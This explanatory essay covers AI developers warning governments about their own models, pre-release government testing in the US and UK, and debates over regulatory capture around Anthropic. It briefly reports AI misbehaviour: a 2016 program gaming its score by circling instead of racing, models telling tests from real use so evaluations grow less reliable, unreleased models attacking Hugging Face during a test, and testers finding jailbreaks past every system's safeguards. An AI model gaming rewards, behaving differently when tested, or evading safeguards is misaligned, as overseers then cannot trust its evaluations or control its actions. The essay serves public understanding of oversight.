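# Why AI developers warn governments about their own models, and how government testing before release works

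## Who builds the models, who tests them, and what is in dispute

The companies that build the most capable AI models regularly tell governments that those models could be dangerous, and several let government bodies test new models before release. On 7 April, the American company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary programme to give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities.

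Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally powerful tool. It also reported continuing discussions with US officials about the model. The order names no company, and the dates alone do not prove that Anthropic's warning led to it. Still, the sequence is a reasonable example of how such events now unfold, and it raises three questions that people often confuse: why developers give such warnings, whether the warnings are true, and what a government can learn by testing a model itself.

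Some critics suspect that developers warn governments about their own models to achieve regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. A company that persuades officials that its product is dangerous may end up helping to write the rules, and large firms can bear compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. Other critics think developers want publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable, or that they want the government's favour. Defenders answer that the dangers are real, that developers see them first, and that a government that learns of them only on release day has too little time to prepare.

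### Motive and truth

A developer can profit from a true warning, so its motives can't settle whether the warning is true, though much of the argument assumes they can. Anthropic's announcement, for example, shows its interests openly. After a period of free use worth up to $100 million, partners would pay a published price for Mythos. Anthropic also said the new hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, a policy from which an American developer stands to gain. These interests have no bearing on whether the flaws Mythos found were real, which the maintainers of the affected software could check for themselves.

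Some early commentators kept the two matters apart. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) judged the decision on its merits in the title of a post written the same day, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A day later Paulo Carvão (2026), in the Forbes column *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, discussed the company's reasons for holding the model back and still called the project a "consequential cybersecurity breakthrough".

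A sincere warning can also be wrong. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Because such tests are too limited to settle the question, a developer could believe in the danger, pay for safeguards, and later learn that the model gave novices little help.

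The two questions also call for different evidence. To judge a company's motives, we have to look at its conduct, including which bills it supports or opposes, where its money goes, and whether it accepts rules that hurt it. Judging whether a warning is true requires results from people who do not work for the company, or events in the world.

A developer's motives do matter when no one else has used the model. Outsiders then have only the developer's word to go on, and its interests are a good reason to discount that word. This is why access for outside testers matters so much to the dispute. If a government's own staff can try the model, then for claims that can be tested, they no longer need to guess at the company's motives.

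How much testing can show is not settled. Testers who get a model to do something dangerous have shown that it can, but those who fail may simply have had too little time, skill or access. Bengio and colleagues also judged that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, because models were more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The frontier moves, so a model can drop out of the class without changing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Its definition also includes agents, which are systems that let a model act through software tools,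 and it counts tools and permissions among the things that move the boundary. This matters for testers because a model with a command line and an internet connection can do things that the same model in a chat window cannot. Executive Order 14409 uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", for a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Most leading American developers therefore guard the weights of their best models closely. Other companies publish theirs, and these models are called "open-weight".

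An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Safeguards, such as refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account, stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer finds weaknesses before someone else exploits them. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), traced the term to the practice of simulating attacks and misuse, which many AI companies had already adopted.

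Testers need to assess a model's abilities and safeguards separately. A model may be able to write a working attack on a bank's computers but reliably refuse to do it, and a tester who sees only the refusal learns nothing about the ability. A strong safeguard matters little on a model that can't do anything dangerous. Britain's testers spend part of their time looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safeguards. The UK government release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says they found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested over two years, but that safeguards are improving.

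Pre-release access lets an outside tester use a model before customers or the public can. Without it, testers must rely on the commercial product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why that is a poor substitute. The product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on how often a customer may query it can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics. Any harm may also have begun by the time they test it.

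Access also varies in depth. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to the model and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester examine the model's weights and inner workings.

Each level includes the one before it, but the labels are not perfectly standard. Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model as part of white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom retraining in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, source code and internal documents. Both papers report that outside testers mostly get black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that even this is at the developer's discretion.

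### The developers

The developers at the centre of the dispute are American. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI also train large models. xAI later took the name SpaceXAI, and Musk has since agreed to rename it again, as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

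Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, so Western government laboratories can download and examine them without permission, but only once everyone else can too. The American testing centre has assessed several this way, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. To test an unreleased model whose weights stay with the company, a tester needs the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

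### From promises to government testing

Cooperation began with promises made on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), all seven promised internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts and covering biological and cyber risks as well as wider effects on society. They also promised to protect unreleased weights and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They did not promise to give government testers access to their models, and the two bodies that now do most government testing did not yet exist.

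Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety. According to Eastern Eye, critics feared that it would slow innovation or duplicate work the companies were already doing. The US AI Safety Institute followed from an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Both institutes used the initials AISI at first, which makes older documents confusing, but today the initials normally mean the British one.

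On 29 August 2024 the American institute secured its first formal agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agreed to a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The American and British institutes also began testing models together, and NIST's list of updates includes a joint evaluation of a model before its release.

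In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain did so first, on 14 February, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original mandate, while Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Kyle's account is more convincing for the testing of dangerous abilities, because the government kept those risks in the institute's remit. The government's release also announced a partnership with Anthropic on the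 use of AI in public services, so Britain was seeking business from a company whose models it tests.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On 3 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government and made it responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The centre kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so it now has a duty to promote the industry whose products it tests.

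Testing before release expanded in 2026. On 5 May, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Four weeks later, Executive Order 14409 gave security agencies a leading part in pre-release review and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interpreted the order as continuing a shift from AI safety towards AI security. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

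That autumn the centre changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had said at the end of September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The federal government has since adopted the term, though some experts find it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The task list on NIST's page for the renamed centre repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

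Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That figure somewhat understates the American effort because evaluators from other parts of the government can join CAISI's tests.

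## The case that risk warnings serve the developers

A developer might warn about its own models to capture its regulators, gain publicity or win favour with the state, and it could have any one of these motives without the others. Critics most often accuse Anthropic of such motives, because it has warned loudly and asked for regulation.

### Capture in theory

The idea that companies want regulation is an old one in economics. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that any industry might use the state's power to coerce, which no company has. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In his account, an industry may want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Newcomers can claim a share of subsidies, so Stigler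 expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry.

Many of Stigler's examples came from transport. By the early 1930s railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. The public seldom stops such rules, because a few producers can organise more easily than many scattered consumers. Stigler took that point from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

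Stigler's "as a rule" was probably too strong, and the economist Sam Peltzman later offered a less absolute version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarises. Rules that do some good can still favour large firms. American law requires trials before a drug goes on sale, and big drug companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Many small banks also closed because of the costs of the 2010 banking reforms. A testing requirement for AI could likewise both make the public safer and entrench the leading developers.

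In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained why moral and commercial arguments for a rule so often appear together. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, he had noticed that industry representatives sometimes feared losing costly rules. His title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors, so neither group had to lie or conspire. In AI, the obvious Baptists are researchers who fear a catastrophe, and the obvious bootleggers are large developers. Anthropic's critics see both in one company, which makes the theory hard to test because the company may support the same law whether it acts from conviction or for profit.

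*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when a regulation that raises every firm's costs can still increase the leading firm's profit. Suppose the leader sells x units at price p with an average cost of AC, so that its profit is (p − AC)x. When the regulation raises costs, smaller rivals cut their output, which raises the price the leader can charge for the same x units. If p rises by more than AC does, the leader's profit increases. The gain is largest when customers can't easily do without the product. A price war, however, costs the leader money until its rivals give up. Salop and Scheffman gave mandatory product standards as an example of a measure that can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leader.

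### A compliance cost, with and without an exemption

Suppose a law makes every developer spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork. The figure is invented, but the proportions are instructive.

| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share of revenue if the law exempts firms below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
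| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the cost might force the smallest firm to close while hardly affecting the largest, which is the capture argument in its simplest form. With the exemption, the smallest firm pays nothing and the largest still pays $10 million, so the law slightly favours the smaller of the two.

Large firms keep some advantage despite the exemption. A firm with $500 million in revenue bears a burden a hundred times heavier, relative to its size, than the $50 billion firm does, and a firm just below the threshold has a reason to stay there. The industry may also have wanted the law and accepted the exemption to get it passed. Stigler found that small firms usually get more through politics than their market share would give them. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily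 input, while the largest received only 3.8%.

The example also assumes that every firm can comply if it spends enough, but some kinds of product cannot satisfy certain rules. A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release would cost little for a company that keeps its weights private, but no amount of spending would let a company that publishes its weights comply. An exemption based on revenue would not help a large open-weight developer.

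### Sacks, Baker and Anthropic's replies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex", according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

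Clark called the attack "perplexing". He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry, and compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted firms with revenue below $500 million, and said the company had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

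The point about the exemption is good. The point about customers is weaker, because most startups that buy Claude don't train rival models, so a company could want more customers and still want few competitors.

Sacks had interests too. The New York Times reviewed hundreds of his investments and concluded that he had positioned himself to benefit personally from his government role, which he denied (Fortune, 2025). Such interests don't refute either his argument or Anthropic's warnings.

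By March 2026 Sacks had left the czar's post to co-chair the president's science and technology council, and he was making a more careful argument. On the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, he said that Anthropic wanted developers to need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips abroad. He conceded that the company's motive might be ideological but called the policy a form of capture regardless, because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group, published the remarks. His argument now depends on whom the rules would burden, which is much easier to investigate than what anyone at Anthropic believes.

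In June Amodei published an essay arguing that the risks had arrived and that the government should regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical testing. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* objected that only rich companies could afford such tests and that the policy would suppress open-source models. It quoted the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand's paraphrase of Amodei's position: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had taken a similar position in November 2025, when its founders interviewed Sacks. The description of the interview, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), promises to expose a "regulatory capture playbook" and calls open source America's secret weapon.

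The dispute intensified again in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had told him Amodei believed Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly addressed the claim. It remains hearsay, and the argument about rules does not depend on it.

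Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that the testing it had advocated would be more rigorous for frontier models than for less advanced ones. In his view, AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to regulation, mainly the computing power that the best models need. He also welcomed a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body like FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision.

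Sacks replied that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that license American drivers, would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Kahn thought the analogy weakened Sacks's case. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Big chains probably comply more easily, he argued, but the public is still better off with the rules.

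Sacks made what is probably his best argument on 21 August. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his prediction that voluntary standards and pre-release testing would later become law, and that regulators would then hold open and closed models to the same standards. Nobody can monitor or recall an open model after its release, so the government might have to ban it. Amodei's revenue thresholds don't answer this objection, and he had said he supported testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier. He would have to reply that the law can treat open models differently, and he did say he wanted rules that leave room for them. Whether the law would do so depends on details that neither man has settled.

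### What policy experts feared in 2024

Before most of these exchanges, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), had studied capture in American AI policy. Kevin Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and other groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

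| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power for university researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
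| Media capture | Influence on policymakers through the media | 7 |

The counts measure how often experts considered a channel important, but they don't establish that it changed a policy. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

Their fears also differed from Sacks's. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought compliance costs could hardly keep anyone out of a business with "billion-dollar training runs". Our hypothetical $10 million would be 1% of the cost of such a run. Another said that developers weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds, since by August 2026 Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a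 year, according to Kahn.

A former congressional staffer suggested something closer to the textbook theory, that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because doing so costs them little and forces competitors to meet the same standard. This is plausible for AI because the largest developers already run their own safety tests.

Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that stood to gain from them. Their examples included 2023 statements by Andreessen Horowitz and two prominent advocates of open models, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun, then at Meta.

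Critics on the left generally share the experts' fear of weak regulation. On the page for its paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin describes how large AI companies control the narrative and influence regulation. The lab draws lessons from efforts to prevent capture by the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including calls for binding rules to manage conflicts of interest between government and industry. Critics also charge that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from present harms. An AI ethics researcher interviewed by Wei complained that policymakers, by focusing on text and image generation, ignored surveillance, policing and military uses, and that developers disowned responsibility for such uses. Sacks, on the right, argued in May 2026 that talk of AI safety can also distract from the danger of monopoly, according to a podcast summary by Shortform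 (2026).

The worry is reasonable because attention is limited. But complaints about the agenda don't show that officials would have done more about surveillance or monopoly if no one had mentioned biological weapons.

### Warnings as advertising

According to the marketing hypothesis, risk warnings can benefit developers even if they lead to no new law. When a company announces that it has built a model too powerful to sell freely, customers and investors remember that the model is powerful. Most outsiders can't use the model, so they can't quickly show that the claim is exaggerated. Selected partners get access that their competitors lack.

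Claude Mythos Preview fitted this description well enough that the hosts of *All-In* (2026) asked, three days after the announcement, whether the decision to withhold it was "serious or marketing stunt". Sacks said that comparable open models were already available and the predicted disasters had not happened. His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya thought that existing models could exploit similar flaws and questioned whether the limited release mainly served Anthropic's partners and its own market position, according to Shortform's summary of the episode. The security expert Gary McGraw made a milder criticism to Fortune (2026). He said that his own field "loves a good story with a flaming pile of broken stuff" and warned that the story told by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can go beyond the facts.

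Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to impress investors because both were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Ma (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, but Kahn linked the growth partly to demand for its coding tools, and the figures don't show whether risk warnings contributed.

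Baker's main complaint about Amodei is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. He said that the warnings had turned the public against AI, fed opposition to new data centres and made business harder for AI companies. Warnings with those effects could still be good advertising for Anthropic, but only if they won over corporate buyers while the public's alarm hurt the whole industry.

According to Ma, Amodei replied that people already distrusted companies and governments, and that only results such as cured diseases, not marketing, would change this. Until then, he said, honesty about the risks was right in itself and might also earn more trust than silence. Because he acknowledged this possible benefit, his reply doesn't settle whether the warnings are motivated by self-interest.

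### Warnings as a route to partnership

A company might also warn the government to make itself indispensable. Officials who know they don't understand a technology turn to people who do, and those people often work for the dominant companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this dependence, rapid change and concentrated resources as reasons AI is especially prone to capture. The company that explains a threat can also suggest how to measure it, sell the tools to counter it and argue that the country needs its own developers to stay ahead. One of Wei's interviewees compared the situation to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

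Baker came close to this hypothesis when he described a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government decide who may use the most powerful AI. Amodei's 2025 statement, written to show that he was on good terms with the administration, could also support the suspicion. It lists a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and work on classified networks. In the same statement, he argued against selling advanced American chips to China, a policy that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

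Money alone is a poor explanation for why a company would seek partnership with the government. The defence agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 1.4% of the $7 billion annual revenue rate that Amodei reported in the same document. A company seeking partnership would have to want something larger, such as influence over standards or protection from foreign rivals.

Being useful to the government also does not guarantee its favour. On 19 April 2026 The Information ran the headline *NSA Uses Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist*. The National Security Agency, America's main signals-intelligence service, is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that the agency's use of Mythos despite the blacklist shows the company is indispensable, while a sceptic could say that a company whose main aim was official favour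 would have avoided the blacklist.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If developers seek capture of the kind Sacks describes, they should support licensing, mandatory tests and other rules with high fixed costs, especially rules that match what they already do. They should also favour restrictions on open weights, resist exemptions for smaller firms unless a bill would fail without them, and oppose measures that slow the leaders while others catch up. This hypothesis does not explain why a developer would volunteer for measures that would slow it down and keep supporting them when they are close to becoming law.

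Under the kind of capture that Wei's interviewees and the left-wing critics fear, developers would do nearly the opposite. They would praise regulation in public but weaken it in private, prefer voluntary commitments to binding law, try to move legal duties onto the businesses that use their models, and talk more readily about distant catastrophes than about liability for present harms. Critics who say "regulatory capture" without specifying which kind can treat any position a company takes as proof.

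If the marketing hypothesis is correct, developers would tend to issue warnings around product launches and fundraising. They would stress abilities that customers would pay for, such as finding flaws in software, and say little about failures that would embarrass the company. They would lift restrictions once the publicity faded, even if the danger remained, and would be reluctant to let independent testers check their claims. Long delays that lose sales, or published evidence that a company cannot control its own model, would count against the hypothesis.

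A developer seeking partnership with the government would welcome government testers, offer officials early access, help write standards, pursue security contracts and support controls on foreign competitors. It would also avoid public fights with whichever administration is in office. Early access is weak evidence of this motive, because a company that was only frightened of its own model would offer it too. Turning down government business over how the military may use a model would be much stronger evidence against it.

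## The case that the warnings are sincere and justified

Developers who warn governments about their own models usually rely on four claims. They see dangerous abilities before anyone else. The harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. No company can slow down much on its own without falling behind its rivals. And governments have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that companies lack. If all four are true, a developer should tell the government what it has found and let officials test the model, even if it also profits from doing so.

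The day before David Sacks accused him of fear-mongering, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an unusually personal warning, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the text of a speech he had given in Berkeley. In it he compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark said that when we turn on the light, we find "true creatures", AI systems that nobody fully understands.

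Clark's policy request was fairly modest. He wanted the public to force developers to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Such disclosure costs a small company far less than the licensing Sacks later described. But Clark also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which anyone who already suspects a strategy will read as evidence of one.

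### Who sees the danger first

Developers see their models before anyone else does. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A mathematician at Anthropic had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test.

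In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalled a night in mid-2023 after the first good results from a new way of training models to reason. He and a colleague stayed at the office and wondered how to alert people to what was coming. The public could not try such a model until September 2024.

But developers may not understand a model well just because they see it first. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and he thinks it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable a model is. Developers also choose which results to publish, so a company could exaggerate one danger and miss another without lying.

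Defenders can accept all of this and treat it as a reason for outside testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would inspect both the training process and finished models, and report incidents. This is a good answer if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

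### Who would pay for a disaster

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A factory has too little reason to stop polluting a river if only people downstream suffer, and a developer with a dangerous model is in a similar position. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage of $200 billion would equal about three years of Anthropic's revenue at its July rate of $65 billion a year.

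The threat of lawsuits can take the place of government testing for moderate harms, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to be careful. It works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, or that kills people before anyone can sue.

Amodei wants both liability and regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes passages in which Amodei wrote that companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Critics who think developers want weak rules would not have predicted that position, although stating it in an essay does not commit him to anything.

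### Why companies want rules for everyone

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. The table gives invented scores for how well one of them does.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns each company one point more than slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would score 3 if both slowed down. A government can change their choice by imposing a penalty of more than one point on any company that races.

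A cartel has the same payoff table, because two firms that fix prices do better than if they competed, but each is tempted to cheat. The table therefore doesn't show whether restraint protects the public or only the companies' profits. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also says it would let developers do vital safety work without giving up commercial advantage, but a critic would expect a cartel's organiser to make the same claim.

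The industry's reaction made the suspicion worse. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they use, had dissented two days earlier. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. *阿莫迪的响指* (锦缎, 2026), from a Chinese business commentary account, says competitors might jointly ask to be slowed down because there is danger ahead or because the leaders want to make their lead permanent, and its "cruellest guess" is that both are true.

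Outsiders can tell a safety rule from a cartel by checking how developers use the extra time. Under Amodei's plan, developers would use it to make models safer, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. If developers used it to cut costs instead, the critics would be right that the rule was a cartel.

Amodei's own account of Anthropic also weakens the claim that companies can't slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and rivals adopt the same practices to compete. If the industry works that way, caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage than the table implies. Anthropic has also slowed down alone, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).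 Amodei called this delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. So the claim probably holds only in a weaker form, that a company can delay alone by weeks, but not by the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

A blunter objection is that companies this frightened of their models should not build them. Anthropic has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and the journalist Derek Thompson pointed out to Clark that American law does not let private companies build those. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, so society has to decide how to govern the factory. A ban would therefore block AI's useful products too, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic should be the one to build it. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology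 first, and that a careful company at the front can improve everyone's behaviour. Mowshowitz objects that such a company also makes everyone race faster. Officials need to know about a dangerous model whether or not anyone should have built it, so the case for telling governments doesn't depend on who is right.

### What governments know

A company that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon can't compare the answers with classified weapons research, and its staff may not recognise which detail matters most. Security agencies can do both, and they may also know which software flaws hostile states already exploit. Without that knowledge, a company could raise the alarm over something harmless or overlook something serious.

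In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself raises the difficulty, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. An official may know a great deal about anthrax but very little about how to get the best performance out of a model. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency, since a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the most important risks.

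By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory tests in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or government-authorised private testers would run the tests, which would be one way to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

Early access is also risky, because an intelligence agency that receives a model with exceptional hacking skills can use it as well as test it. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block models only over those four risks, with protection against political favouritism, and he doubts that either governments or companies can safely be trusted with sole control of AI. His argument therefore supports access for government testers much more strongly than unrestricted access for the security services.

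### Evidence that the warnings are sincere

Clark and Amodei voiced their fears years before they had a chatbot to sell. In December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, they published a blog post about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The program's goal was a high score, and it could get one without finishing the race. It drove the boat in circles, hitting the same high-scoring barrel again and again and repeatedly setting the boat on fire. According to Clark, Amodei loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem". The blog post is better evidence than Clark's later memory of being "a little frightened" at OpenAI, or Pachocki's memory of his night at the office, because people can reshape memories to fit what they now believe.

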